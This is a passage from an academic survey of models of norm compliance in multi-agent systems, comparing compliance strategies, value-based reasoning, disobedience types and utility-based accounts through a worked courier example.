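The claim that norms demand respect sounds odd for parking rules. A city that tows cars from a fire lane wants the lane clear, and its threat to tow invites drivers to obey for the sake of their cars. The city still has a reason to care about motives, since it cannot watch every lane, and drivers who respect the rule will keep the lane clear when nobody is watching. This shows that an authority should hope for respect, but it does not show that the norm demands it. If it did, every driver who stayed out of the lane for fear of a tow would be breaking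 the rule in a way nobody could detect.

It is easier to accept the weaker claim that authorities often try to appeal to the better motive even when they punish. Some researchers distinguish punishment, which only imposes a loss, from sanction, which also shows the offender that others disapprove because a norm has been broken. Deducting a fine from a courier's account without explanation works only if the courier cares about its budget, whereas a fine with an explanation also works on a courier that cares about the rule.

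Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, recall Kant's view that acting in accordance with the law has moral worth only if done for the sake of the law. They suggest that moral worth is perhaps not an issue with machines, and that conformity may be enough. Relying on conformity alone is reasonable only while fines and inspections remain in place.

### Four families of theories

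Theories of why people comply with norms fall into four main families, and López y López's types are spread unevenly over them:

- Rational choice theories explain compliance by its costs and benefits. The pressured, opportunistic and selfish types belong here.
- Theories of conditional preference hold that people prefer to conform provided that others do too. The simple imitator is the closest type, although a person with such a preference would look at how common compliance is, and the imitator can act on a single example.
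- Theories of thoughtless conformity hold that people have learned not to think about the norm. Joshua Epstein's example is that when he went upstairs to dress one morning, he never considered being a nudist for the day.
- Theories of internalisation hold that people come to follow the norm as an end in itself.

The social type could belong to either of the last two families, because it is defined only by the agent's acceptance of every norm. A courier that gives way out of conviction fits that definition, and so does one that gives way without thinking.

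Research on internalisation also describes how the motive changes, in up to three steps. At first, the agent still regards the norm as a norm, but guilt and pride replace outside enforcement. Later, the norm becomes a personal goal. For example, someone who gave up meat for ethical reasons may come to dislike the taste, and would then avoid meat even without the ethical belief. At the deepest level, the agent complies without making a decision, as when a driver brakes at a red light.

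All three steps are reversible. A driver who stops automatically at a red light can still override the habit when a police officer waves the cars through.

EMIL-I-A is an agent architecture that implements the first of these steps. Its agents begin by weighing a norm's benefits and drawbacks. An agent internalises the norm once the norm is salient enough and the agent has reached the same decision so many times that further calculation would be a waste. Salience is the agent's estimate of how important a norm is in its group. It rises when the agent sees others obey the norm, invoke it or punish offenders, and falls when the agent sees violations, especially unpunished ones. If salience drops below a threshold, the agent goes back to calculating.

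The courier could pass through several of López y López's types in this way. Suppose it starts out selfish and refuses late changes under N5 to avoid the fine. After enough identical decisions in a network that takes the norm seriously, it stops comparing the budget with the rating and just refuses. If the network abolished the fine, the courier would keep refusing for a while, as a social agent would. Once it had seen enough couriers accept changes without being punished, it would start calculating again, find no fine, and accept them too. In the thesis, however, an agent keeps its strategy for life, so it can't move between types.

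In a simulated market for web services, agents that could internalise norms cooperated more than agents that only calculated their own advantage, and adapted better when conditions changed unpredictably. Because the comparison is with self-interested agents, it does not show whether internalisers would also do better than agents that were social from the start.

### Justifying a violation by the values behind the norm

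None of the agents described so far takes a norm's purpose into account, but Bench-Capon and Modgil think an agent should. They point out that agents in the usual designs have a fixed set of possible desires, so one can explain why a desire is active but not why the agent has it. They base an agent's goals on values, such as life, pleasure, justice or safety. These values give the agent reasons for its goals, and its ranking of the values decides between competing reasons.

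The agent reasons with arguments for and against actions. Each argument is a claim that an action promotes or demotes some value. One argument defeats another if its value ranks at least as high in the agent's ordering. An agent can also challenge an argument's facts, for example by denying that the action would promote the value.

N4 sends couriers on the long route during school hours. The argument "take the long route, because it protects children" competes with "take the short route, because the parcel will arrive on time". A courier that ranks safety above punctuality takes the long route. If the norm specifies only the hours, it also applies on a public holiday, when the school is empty. The detour then protects nobody, so the first argument fails and the courier has a justification for taking the short route. A selfish courier would take the short route on both school days and holidays,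 and a social courier would take the long route on both.

The justification could still fail if the courier also values keeping its word, since it agreed to the norms when it joined the network. Bench-Capon and Modgil want honesty to rank very high, because some other value will usually give an agent a reason to break an agreement. If the courier ranks honesty above punctuality, it makes the pointless detour. How freely such an agent breaks norms therefore depends largely on where it ranks honesty, and a designer could change its behaviour greatly by changing that ranking.

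Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and then begs for food in winter. Suppose the society forbids playing in summer. To keep that norm from collapsing, it must punish those who break it, so it also forbids giving them food. Without food the grasshopper will die, and an ant that refused merely for its own pleasure would be selfish. They justify the refusal by adding justice as a value and ranking it above the other agent's life. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father faces the same choice and forgives, because he ranks mercy above justice. Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest a compromise in which an agent must meet a first request but is forbidden to meet any later one.

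The values can also determine how an agent breaks a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider a driver in Britain who must keep left but meets a stationary obstacle while another car is approaching. Both drivers can still stop. Each is given five options (continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement), and all 25 combinations are worked through.

Continuing or slowing down means hitting the obstacle, whatever the other driver does. Stopping is safe but ends the journey. Changing lane causes a head-on collision if the other car continues or slows down, but only delays the other driver if that car stops. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. The paper concludes that most drivers would stop and obey the law. If no car is coming, changing lane is better than stopping or using the pavement, so the same values determine both whether the driver breaks the rule and how. The agents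 in the thesis cannot choose how to break a norm, because they can only accept or reject it.

However, a justification is only as good as the ranking of values behind it. A reckless driver who values progress enough can justify swerving into the path of an oncoming car in the hope that it will stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require the ranking to be acceptable, and draw on a test from earlier work, which says that an agent should not prefer a minor value for itself to a more important value for somebody else. A courier that pushes past a medical carrier to arrive on time fails this test because it puts its punctuality above a patient's life, while one that takes the short route past an empty school passes. The thesis's model cannot tell the defensible violation from the indefensible one, because a selfish courier violates both norms for the same reason.

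They propose taking acceptable rankings from court decisions, which often reveal which value a judge preferred, and from stories written to teach a moral. They reject machine learning from large sets of cases because it finds the usual rule, and an agent needs guidance on the exceptions. They also expect several rankings to be acceptable at once and think some variety among agents may be welcome.

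When an action affects several values, they count only the most preferred one, the same shortcut that López y López takes with goals.

### Getting around a norm

*Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (Kammler, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, presents simulated agents that can not only obey or violate a norm but also circumvent it while obeying it. For example, a courier required by N2 to log every stop could park once, deliver to six buildings on foot and log a single stop. It would have done what the norm literally requires but left the network with a poor record of its deliveries.

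Kammler attributes the differences to perspective, since each agent interprets the norm according to its own needs and values and attends only to the parts that concern it. His test case is a set of restaurants, where guests and owners have different needs and therefore different interests in the same rule. He compares runs without the norm, runs in which agents can only obey it, and runs in which they can respond in different ways.

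In López y López's model, too, couriers with different goals can respond differently to the same norm. Her model cannot account for circumvention, though, because it does not include the purposes of norms. One has to know the purpose of N2, as Bench-Capon and Modgil's agents do, to see that the single log entry defeats it.

Kammler's intended users are policymakers who want to test a rule on an artificial population. The norms are separate objects in the program so that these users can change one without rebuilding the agents. Circumvention may be the most useful response for them to simulate, because a rule that everyone obeys but gets around looks successful in the compliance figures.

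### Sorting acts of disobedience

The four types of disobedience that Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish apply to single acts, because an authority usually sees what an agent did and not what kind of agent it is. One courier could commit all four by pushing past a medical carrier on different occasions. It might do so because it is late (direct disobedience), because it is rushing insulin to someone who has collapsed (justified exception), to protest openly that the network defines "medical carrier" too broadly (civil disobedience), or to show that its owner can afford the fine (trolling).

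Each type calls for a different response.

| Type | Reason the agent gives | Attitude to being seen | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | none that justifies the act | wants to hide it | sanction it, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | a justification | indifferent | record the breach and waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | an explanation of why the rule should change | wants to be seen | sanction it, and log it as a case for reform |
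| Trolling | none | wants to be seen | sanction it, and keep it out of the reform process |

A fifth category covers agents that broke a norm unintentionally and have an excuse, such as not knowing about the norm. They usually receive a milder response, and their cases may show that the institution should publicise its rules better.

The institution first works out which norms applied and whether the agent breached any, then classifies the breach and selects the matching response. Slavkovik and colleagues keep the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them, so waiving a fine leaves the norm unchanged and the breach on record. In López y López's model, by contrast, exceptions are part of the norm itself, so an excused agent has not breached it.

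The classification depends heavily on what the agent says about its act. The institution checks whether a justification is relevant, consistent and supported by the available evidence, but a selfish courier still has an incentive to invent one. If it expects the network to believe a story about insulin and waive the fine, the punishment no longer threatens its budget and P falls to zero. Reasons that are hard to check would therefore lead some selfish agents that would otherwise comply to break the norm. Civil disobedience is harder to exploit because the agent has to accept the sanction.

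Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent might decide which act to perform. Their method compares options in pairs and weighs each reason by how strongly it supports one option and how strongly it counts against the other. An option is acceptable if the support for it is at least as great as the weight against it, and required if the weight against the alternative exceeds the support for the alternative.

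An example applies the method to activists who openly break a platform's rule on explicit images, which also covers videos on breast self-examination. Public health, pressure for reform and openness give posting a support of 8 and count against obeying with a weight of 5. Avoiding a ban and keeping norms stable give obeying a support of 4 and count against posting with a weight of 3. Protest is acceptable because the support for posting (8) is at least as great as the weight against it (3), and required because the weight against obeying (5) exceeds the support for it (4).

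If the support for obeying rose from 4 to 5, protest would no longer be required, and the agent could reasonably obey or protest. The strategies in the thesis and a complete BOID ranking don't leave an agent this choice, because each settles on one answer. The weights are the method's weak point, because Slavkovik and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and a difference of one point decides whether the agent must break the rule.

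### What each classification sorts

The table describes the same event, a courier pushing past a medical carrier in breach of N1, in the terms of each classification.

| Classification | What it sorts | Its categories | How it describes the courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategies | dispositions of agents | social, fearful, greedy, rebellious, pressured, opportunistic, selfish, imitating, reciprocating | a type that rejects N1, such as selfish or rebellious |
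| BOID | priority orders among attitudes | social, selfish, simple-minded and others | a desire or an intention outranked the obligation |
| Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum | reasons for accepting and obeying | sanctions, legitimacy, respect for norms as such | no reason for obeying was strong enough |
| Four families of theories | explanations of compliance | rational choice, conditional preference, thoughtless conformity, internalisation | the delay outweighed the fine, too few others give way, or the courier has no habit of giving way and has not internalised the norm |
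| Value-based reasoning | priority orders among values | any ranking, if it is acceptable | punctuality ranked above a patient's life |
| Perspectives on a norm | responses to a particular norm | obey, obey and circumvent, violate | a violation |
| Types of disobedience | acts | direct, justified exception, civil disobedience, trolling | depends on the courier's reason, its openness and its attitude to the fine |

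## Compliance as a single utility sum

In the utility account, an agent adds up everything it stands to gain or lose by complying with a norm, does the same for violating it, and complies exactly when complying has the higher total. Unlike the earlier classifications, this account does not sort agents, reasons or acts into kinds.

The courier's three goals are worth 17 together. If it takes the long route under N4, it misses the noon delivery (8) and earns a commendation that helps its rating (4), which leaves 13. If it takes the short route, the fine breaks its budget (5), which leaves 12. So it takes the long route. In general, complying leaves 17 − H + W and violating leaves 17 − P, so the courier complies when

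P + W > H

| Norm | H | P + W | Utility sum | Selfish courier of the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1: give way to medical carriers | 8 | 5 | R | R |
| N2: log every stop | 0 | 8 | C | C |
| N3: report fallen parcels | 0 | 0 | R | R |
| N4: take the long route in school hours | 8 | 9 | C | R |
| N5: refuse late changes to orders | 4 | 5 | C | C |

N3 is a tie, and the courier rejects it because complying takes a little effort. The two couriers disagree only about N4, because the selfish courier does not add the commendation to the fine.

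That result depends on the size of the numbers, not just their order. If the noon delivery were worth 10, the courier's goals would rank as before, but it would take the short route because 9 is less than 10. The strategies of López y López can work from a ranking alone, but the sum requires figures that somebody has to supply.

### Chances, degrees and whole plans

If enforcement is uncertain, the agent weights each sanction by its chance of arriving. With q as the chance of the punishment and r as the chance of the reward, it complies when

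q·P + r·W > H

If the commendation under N4 is certain, the courier takes the long route as long as the chance of a fine is above 80%. If the fine is certain, the chance of the commendation must be above 75% for the courier to take that route. Under N1, the courier would not give way to medical carriers however likely the fine was, because even a certain fine is worth only 5 against 8.

The same method handles partial effects, which the all-or-nothing accounting can't. Suppose the commendation raises the courier's chance of keeping a good rating from 70% to 90%. The commendation is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 instead of 4, so the courier takes the short route. If loading priority raises the chance of arriving by noon by 5 percentage points, it is worth 0.4, so logging stops is still worthwhile if the effort is less than 0.4.

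A supporter of the utility account would also object to taking norms one at a time. If all five norms are active on the same morning, the rule above makes the courier log its stops, take the long route, refuse late changes and push past medical carriers. It then loses all three goals and has only the commendation, worth 4, to set against them. Comparing all 32 combinations of decisions gives a much better plan, which is to log stops and reject everything else. The fines break the budget, but the courier keeps its delivery and its rating, worth 12. (Logging is worth doing in either plan, so both figures leave it out.)

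This plan is worse for the network. It also takes more work to find, since each extra norm doubles the number of combinations. Ten norms would give 1,024.

Comparing whole plans is most useful when norms contradict each other. Suppose the courier from the earlier example, which must use the shortest route for medicines and the long route in school hours, is fined for breaking either rule. If it takes the short route, it loses the budget and ends with a total utility of 12. If it takes the long route, it loses the delivery and the budget but earns the commendation, and ends with 8. It therefore takes the short route.

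*Obligation by Utility*, a slide on specifying business systems, recommends a similar method because specifications that deal in goals are likely to contain conflicts, and standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) is too rigid to handle them. It suggests drawing possible behaviour as a tree that branches where a choice is available, and working with costs or utilities along the paths.

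### Agents that weigh obligations by cost

Agent researchers had begun to build such calculations into software before the thesis. Barbuceanu's *Agents That Work in Harmony by Knowing and Fulfilling Their Obligations* (1998) presents a programming language whose agents work out their obligations and prohibitions from their place in an organisation, and decide which obligations to break when these conflict. *Role of obligations in multiagent coordination* (Barbuceanu, Gray and Mankovski, 1999) applies the approach to business processes that run across several companies' networks, where people must trust agents to act for them. The agents count a broken obligation as a loss and look for the resolution with the smallest loss.

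In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000) write that, on a utilitarian view, an agent fulfils an obligation whenever the chance of being caught times the size of the punishment exceeds the expected cost of fulfilling it. They add that this is usually not the only reason to comply, because a decent society also has a norm that people should fulfil their obligations.

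They use the word "norm" only for behaviour that benefits the group and carries no direct punishment. In their example, an organisation's employees all start work at nine because they take their children to school first. This is only a fact about their behaviour. If nine o'clock becomes the accepted standard, which makes meetings easier to plan, it is a norm, and the employees keep to it during the school holidays too. If the organisation cuts an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times without good reason, it is an obligation.

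Dignum and colleagues rank obligations by the punishment for breaking them and norms by their benefit to society. Each agent then merges these rankings in its own way, which gives it a personality. A "legalistic" agent puts every obligation above its norms, and a "social conformist" does the opposite. The merged ranking can have gaps, so an agent may be unable to compare a duty to its employer with a duty to its family. A utility sum has no such gaps, which is convenient for a programmer, but the agent then ranks the two duties even when its designer did not know how they compare.

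Dignum and colleagues object that agents that decide by utility and probability have a fixed social attitude. Such an agent can't turn from altruistic to selfish after somebody cheats it. They also object that a static utility function gives a norm the same influence in all circumstances, although an agent should readily break a norm against deleting files when a file contains a virus.

Both complaints are valid against simple utility functions, but neither rules out better ones. Sen's rule for granting favours includes a running balance of help given and received, so an agent that uses it becomes less generous towards a cheat. The virus case is easier to handle, because a sum over consequences would include the extra harm of keeping an infected file.

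Boella and Lesmo's 2001 agent estimates the chance of punishment by predicting how the enforcer will react. The enforcer has its own goals and may fail to detect violations. Suppose the inspector for N5 earns a bonus worth 3 for each fine and spends effort worth 2 on the paperwork. The courier expects a fine and refuses late changes. If the network cuts the bonus to 1, the bonus is worth less than the effort, so the courier expects no fine and accepts the changes, although the text of the norm is the same. In their review, Criado and colleagues object that Boella and Lesmo don't explain how to model the enforcer or how the prediction enters the utility function. They also describe a 2010 model by Fagundes and colleagues in which self-interested agents compare the expected utility of the states that would follow from obeying and from violating.

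### Whether incentives can hold a society together

Conte and Castelfranchi doubted that agents of this kind could keep a society in order. They defined an incentive as extra utility that an outside body attaches to an action because the action is good for everyone. They compared agents that respond only to incentives with agents that follow norms for reasons of their own. They expected that when punishment is uncertain, violations would spread quickly among the incentive-based agents and compliance might collapse. Among the norm-following agents, compliance would fluctuate or decline gradually.

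These were predictions, but simple arithmetic shows how a collapse could happen. Suppose 100 identical couriers each receive a late change every day, and one inspector can fine at most 40 of them. Under N5, refusing a change is worthwhile only if the chance of a fine for accepting it is above 80%. While fewer than 50 couriers accept, the chance stays above 80%, so all of them do better to refuse. At 50 the chance is exactly 80%, and refusing is no longer worthwhile for anyone. Once all 100 accept, the chance is 40%.

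If the inspector goes on holiday for a week, every courier starts accepting changes. When the inspector returns, each courier faces a 40% chance of a fine and keeps accepting them. The couriers' own calculations would not make them comply again, but the network could do so by hiring two more inspectors for a while. Compliance collapses this abruptly partly because the couriers are identical. Couriers with different ratings and budgets would stop complying at different points, though each one that stopped would lower the chance of a fine for the rest.

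Conte and Castelfranchi also pointed to evidence that incentives can make people comply less. In one such effect, which psychologists call overjustification, people who receive a reward for something they already liked doing may do less of it once the reward stops, and sometimes before. The rule P + W > H can't reproduce this effect, because a reward that helps any goal always raises the total.

### Adding shame, fear and hope

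One response is to put more into the sum. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2012), in *Determining the Willingness to Comply With Norms*, took three factors from the social theorist Jon Elster and combined them in one formula, which they tested in the longer article of 2013:

willingness = (a·S + b·E + c·M) / (a + b + c)

S is self-interest, meaning how well the state that the norm requires suits the agent's desires. E is what the agent expects from punishments and rewards, and M is emotion. All three range from −1 to 1. The weights a, b and c range from 0 to 1, represent the agent's personality, and stay the same for every norm.

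The emotional factor has two parts. Shame is as strong as the norm's salience, so it can only favour obeying. Fear and hope depend on what the agent thinks breaking the norm would lead to, and can favour either obeying or violating it.

An agent obeys the norm if its willingness exceeds a threshold, which is 0.1 in the main tests. Between −0.1 and 0.1, it ignores the norm. Below −0.1, it forms a desire to do the opposite of what the norm requires, such as speeding up because the norm requires it to slow down. None of López y López's agents would do this.

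In the worked example, a program plans routes for a man with a fast new car. A norm requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain, and it is raining in a crowded area where he wants to show the car off. His desire not to slow down is 0.9, so S is −0.9. Fines there are low, so E is 0.25. The norm has the highest salience and he is very anxious to avoid an accident, so M is 1. With equal weights, willingness is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.12, and the program decides to obey.

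The experiments used the seven personalities that result from switching each factor on or off. The same numbers give these decisions:

| Factors counted | Willingness | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest ("egoist") | −0.90 | violate |
| Sanctions ("cautious") | 0.25 | obey |
| Emotions ("emotional") | 1.00 | obey |
| Self-interest and sanctions | −0.33 | violate |
| Self-interest and emotions | 0.05 | ignore |
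| Sanctions and emotions | 0.63 | obey |
| All three | 0.12 | obey |

Deciding to obey only creates a desire to slow down. The strength of that desire is 0.29, which combines the willingness with the relevance of the norm (0.75, because the forecast gives a 75% chance of rain). The driver's desire to go fast is still 0.9. Unless a later reasoning step changes these values, a planner that follows the stronger desire would break the norm that the agent has just decided to obey.

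Some of the arithmetic is questionable. Fear is the average of the consequences, weighted by their probabilities, so when there is only one consequence, its probability cancels out. The program calculates a fear of 1 for an accident with a 25% chance, and it would calculate the same fear if the chance were one in a million.

The formula also averages the strengths of the desires a norm hinders. If a norm hindered the courier's delivery, budget and rating, with strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss would be about 0.57. If it hindered only the delivery, the loss would be 0.8, so the formula would treat hindering all three goals as less bad than hindering one. Under the thesis's rule the two losses would be equal, and under addition hindering all three would be far worse. A true sum would therefore improve on this formula.

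Criado and colleagues ran the seven personalities through 1,000 rounds with randomly generated norms, goals and beliefs. Egoist agents ignored the most norms. Egoist and cautious agents each violated about as many as they obeyed, and emotional agents obeyed the most. In another 1,000 rounds about the rain norm, egoist agents never obeyed, cautious agents usually did, and agents that combined sanctions with emotions were the most law-abiding.

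Most of these results follow from the set-up. The split is even because random norms are as likely to help an agent's goals as to hinder them. Shame can only push agents towards obeying. The rounds confirm that the program works as designed, but not that people decide this way, and tests with people were still future work in 2013.

### A personal weight for following norms

Behavioural economists, who study how people actually make economic choices, have a simpler addition. They give each person a weight k for following norms and add it to the benefits of complying:

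P + W + k > H

Ordinary self-interest is the case where k is zero. With any k above zero, the courier reports fallen parcels under N3. With k above 3, it also gives way to medical carriers, so it complies with all five norms.

Models of this kind differ in what the weight multiplies. In Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber's model, it multiplies a score for how socially appropriate an action is, from −1 for "very inappropriate" to 1 for "very appropriate". They get the scores by asking people to rate actions and paying those whose answer matches the most common one, so that participants report the shared view and not their own. Suppose the courier's weight is 2, and people rate pushing past a medical carrier at −1 and giving way at 1. The difference of 2 adds 4 to the case for giving way, bringing it to 9, against 8 for the delay. If N1 protected sightseeing buses instead, with the same fine and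 delay but ratings of −1/3 and 1/3, the difference would add only 1.3, and the courier would push past.

In Raúl López-Pérez's model, breaking a norm feels worse the more other people respect it. If the weight were 4 when every other courier gave way to medical carriers, and fell in proportion as fewer did, the courier would give way only while more than three quarters of the others did. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov assume that people get utility from following norms and ask which outcomes the norm favours. In their theory, an outcome is less appropriate the more dissatisfied it leaves people when they compare it with what they could have had. Without a theory of what the norm favours, a weight on following it can explain almost any choice after the fact.

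Supporters also like that a single sum puts duty, fear of fines and desire for commissions on one scale, so the agent can trade them off. Castelfranchi, who argues against reducing norms to sanctions, incentives and "utility", would call this a mistake. A courier with k at 3.5 gives way to medical carriers because it is the rule, but would stop doing so if the delivery became worth 9. In Castelfranchi's view, a norm prescribes the motive for following it, so this courier is weighing the norm against other gains in a way the norm does not allow. However, many decent people do break a rule when keeping it would be ruinous, and a finite weight describes them well.

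The weight k also changes how the 100 couriers respond to their inspector. If k is 1.5, refusing late changes is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fine is above 50%, so the network can absorb nearly 80 offenders instead of 50 before compliance collapses. If k is between 2 and 4, the couriers still accept late changes while the inspector is on holiday, but they refuse them again when the inspector returns, because a 40% chance of a fine is now enough. Conte and Castelfranchi expected this rise and fall in compliance from agents with reasons of their own. *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) describes internalised norms as cheaper and more reliable than social control. If k is above 4, the couriers refuse late changes with no inspector at all, which saves the whole cost of inspection.

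## Can one utility function express every type?

Earlier models compared what an agent gains and loses by complying. López y López developed her strategies partly because she found these models "very specific and, therefore, inadequate" for the variety of ways agents treat norms. Many economists, by contrast, think that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if maximising some utility function, so a fearful agent is just a utility maximiser with unusual tastes.

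These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they put different limits on what utility may depend on. If it may depend on any feature of a choice, every type that reaches a decision fits. If it may depend only on what happens to the agent's goals, the social, fearful and greedy types do not fit. If it must also be a sum over those goals, the selfish type does not fit either.

### Utility that depends on anything

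The easiest way to represent a type is to give an option a utility of 1 if the agent would choose it and 0 otherwise. The fearful courier then maximises utility by giving way to medical carriers under N1 and by ignoring fallen parcels under N3.

A utility function can represent only consistent preferences, so none fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. But if the function may treat every norm as a separate case, complying with N1 is compared only with rejecting N1, so no such cycle can arise.

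Among the influenced types, a simple imitator that may choose either option gets the same utility for both. A reasoned imitator that has only seen Birch pay a fine reaches no decision under López y López's formula. No utility function can represent that, because a utility function always either ranks one option above the other or makes them equal.

This representation only restates the agent's decisions. With three goals, there are eight sets of goals that complying might hinder, eight that a punishment might hinder and eight that a reward might benefit, which makes 512 kinds of norm. A list of ones and zeros needs an entry for each kind, and knowing 511 of them does not help predict the last. A weighted sum would determine all 512 entries with only three weights.

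### Utility that depends only on the agent's goals

Suppose now that an option's utility depends only on which goals the agent gains or loses by choosing it. The fearful courier logs its stops under N2 only because of the threat about the lounge. That threat is harmless, so logging and not logging each affect the courier's goals in the same way with or without it. Any function of those effects must rank the two options the same way in both cases, but the courier ranks them differently.

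The greedy courier fails the same test. It would start giving way to medical carriers if the network offered a worthless badge for doing so, even though it would still lose the noon delivery by giving way and break its budget by refusing.

A single utility function also can't express the social courier, but for a different reason. Under N1, the courier gives up its delivery and saves its budget. If a norm reversed the stakes, so that complying would break the budget and the punishment would make the courier miss the delivery, the social courier would still comply, giving up its budget and saving its delivery. To fit both choices, a utility function would have to rank losing the delivery both above and below losing the budget.

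Behavioural economists add a weight k on following norms to the sum, which solves this problem. The courier's three goals are worth 17 together, so a k above 17 produces a social courier and a k of −34 or below produces a rebellious one. The weight does not help with the fearful courier, because obeying N2 adds the same k with or without the threat. That courier would need a separate weight on ignoring a threat, even an empty one. Such a function is possible, but it depends on the text of the norm as well as on what happens to the agent.

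A utility function can easily express the pressured courier. If an option's utility is minus the importance of the goals it hinders, with gains ignored, the courier complies exactly when the punishment would hinder more important goals than complying would.

A utility function can also express the selfish courier, though the function is stranger. If an option gains something more important than it loses, its utility is 1. Otherwise, its utility is minus the importance of what it loses. The gain therefore matters only if it is more important than the loss, in which case the size of the loss makes no further difference.

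The opportunistic courier has a similar utility function, but with zero in place of the loss, so it treats losing all three goals as no worse than losing none. A utility function can also represent a rebellious courier if the courier is indifferent between all options and settles every tie by refusing. Both representations are formally correct, but neither believably describes an agent with goals.

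Imitators and reciprocators do not fit, because they respond to what others have done. The reciprocating courier reports Ash's parcel and leaves Birch's on the road, although the effects on its own goals are the same.

### Utility as a sum over goals

Whether an ordinary sum could replace the strange function for the selfish courier depends on how the importance of a set of goals is calculated. Suppose first that importances add up, which López y López mentions as an alternative to her own rule. Consider N4, the norm about the long route, and two new norms, X and Y. Complying with any of the three hinders the noon delivery.

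| Norm | Punishment hinders | Reward benefits | H | P | W | Selfish courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | budget and rating | nothing | 8 | 9 | 0 | complies |
| Y | nothing | budget and rating | 8 | 0 | 9 | complies |
| N4 | budget | rating | 8 | 5 | 4 | refuses |

Let d, b and r be any weights of zero or more for the delivery, the budget and the rating. Let m be a positive multiplier for gains, in case the courier cares more or less about gaining something than about losing it. A sum reproduces the three decisions only if

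- X: b + r > d
- Y: m(b + r) > d
- N4: b + m·r ≤ d

If m is 1 or more, b + m·r is at least b + r, which is greater than d by the first line, so the third line is false. If m is less than 1, b + m·r is at least m·b + m·r, which is greater than d by the second line, so the third line is false again. Therefore, no weights satisfy all three lines. Adding a fixed weight k for following norms does not change this, because it only replaces d with d − k in every line.

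Giving each goal a weight for gains, b′ or r′, that is unrelated to its weight for losses doesn't solve the problem. The values d = 8, b = 1, r = 8, b′ = 8 and r′ = 1 fit all three norms. But the selfish courier also refuses a version of N4 with the sanctions swapped, in which the punishment hurts its rating and the reward helps its budget. The two refusals require b + r′ ≤ d and r + b′ ≤ d, while X and Y require b + r > d and b′ + r′ > d. The four weights would have to add up to both at most 2d and more than 2d, which is impossible.

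Adding punishment and reward lets two weak reasons combine into a strong one, but the selfish courier does not combine them. This way of deciding is hard to defend, because the courier accepts 9 as enough when it comes from a punishment alone or from a reward alone.

The thesis's rule counts only the most important goal in a set, so the selfish courier compares 5 with 8 for each of the three norms and refuses them all. A sum can reproduce this if the weights are far enough apart. With weights of 9 for the delivery, 3 for the budget and 1 for the rating, the sum gives the thesis's selfish decisions on N1 to N5, including N4, where 3 + 1 is less than 9.

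The same method works for any finite number of goals if no two are equally important. Each goal gets three times the weight of the next one down. The combined weight of all the lower goals, counted twice (once for a punishment and once for a reward), is then less than the weight of the goal above them.

A sum of goal values fails to reproduce the thesis's rule when complying with a norm and breaking it both threaten the same goal. In the earlier example of the impounded van, refusing to give way loses the courier all three goals, worth d + b + r, while complying loses only the one worth d. Yet P and H tie at 8 and the courier refuses. A sum that copied this choice would need d + b + r ≤ d, which makes b and r both zero. But under N5 the courier gives up its rating to save its budget, so b must be greater than r. The failure counts against the thesis's rule, because refusing loses the courier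 everything that complying would, plus two more goals.

### Whether selfish agents can copy rational deciders

The difference between the selfish type and a sum also undermines López y López's claim that selfish agents can represent Conte and Castelfranchi's rational deciders. Rational deciders comply only if obeying has a higher utility than disobeying.

On the natural reading, the utility of obeying includes the reward, so the decider takes the long route under N4 (−8 + 4 = −4, which is higher than −5), while the selfish courier with the same numbers does not take it.

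No selfish courier can copy the decider, whatever importance it gives to its delivery, budget and rating, and whether or not those importances add up. To copy the decider, it would also have to refuse N4 if the network dropped only the commendation (−8 is less than −5) or only the fine (−4 is less than 0). The first refusal means that its budget cannot be more important to it than its delivery, and the second means that its rating cannot be either. But a selfish courier complies with N4 only if its budget or its rating is more important to it than its delivery.

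Her claim is therefore wrong for agents that add rewards and punishments together. It can hold for norms that carry only a reward or only a punishment, because the courier then has no second value to add.

### Absolute priority

Large weights can give one goal nearly absolute priority over another, which designers may want. Suppose a courier should never delay a medical carrier, even by a second, to earn more money. If it measures delays in whole seconds and can earn at most £1,000, a weight of 100,001 per second of delay and 1 per penny earned is enough, because its earnings can never count for more than 100,000.

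Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that this is impossible if both quantities vary continuously. For any given delay, earning £1,000 is better than earning nothing, so there is a gap between the utilities of those two outcomes. Because a shorter delay is always better, whatever the earnings, the gaps for different delays cannot overlap. Every gap on the number line contains at least one fraction, so each delay would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous range contains more delays than there are fractions, so no such utility function exists.

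This result matters for software, even though a computer stores only finitely many values, because outcomes can be uncertain. Suppose the courier can earn a penny by taking a one-in-a-million risk of delaying a carrier by a second. With a weight of 100,001, the expected loss is about a tenth of a penny, so the courier takes the risk. A courier with an absolute priority would refuse. With a higher weight, the first courier would still take a small enough risk. The agents in the thesis avoid this problem because their sanctions are certain.

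Expected utility theory excludes absolute priorities through an assumption called continuity. Roughly, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner showed that preferences without this assumption correspond to lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The agent compares two options by the first number in their lists and looks at the second only if the first numbers are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that make a series of decisions, and identifies a simple condition under which the agent needs a list of two numbers.

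*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) recommends that some requirements should override other aims instead of being added to them in a weighted sum, because a large enough gain in user satisfaction can offset a breach of privacy or of the law in such a sum.

A courier that gave absolute priority to staying out of medical carriers' way would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some tiny risk of obstructing one. A more workable design is a gate, which rejects any plan whose risk exceeds a set limit and lets the courier choose freely among the rest.

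### What a reward signal can express

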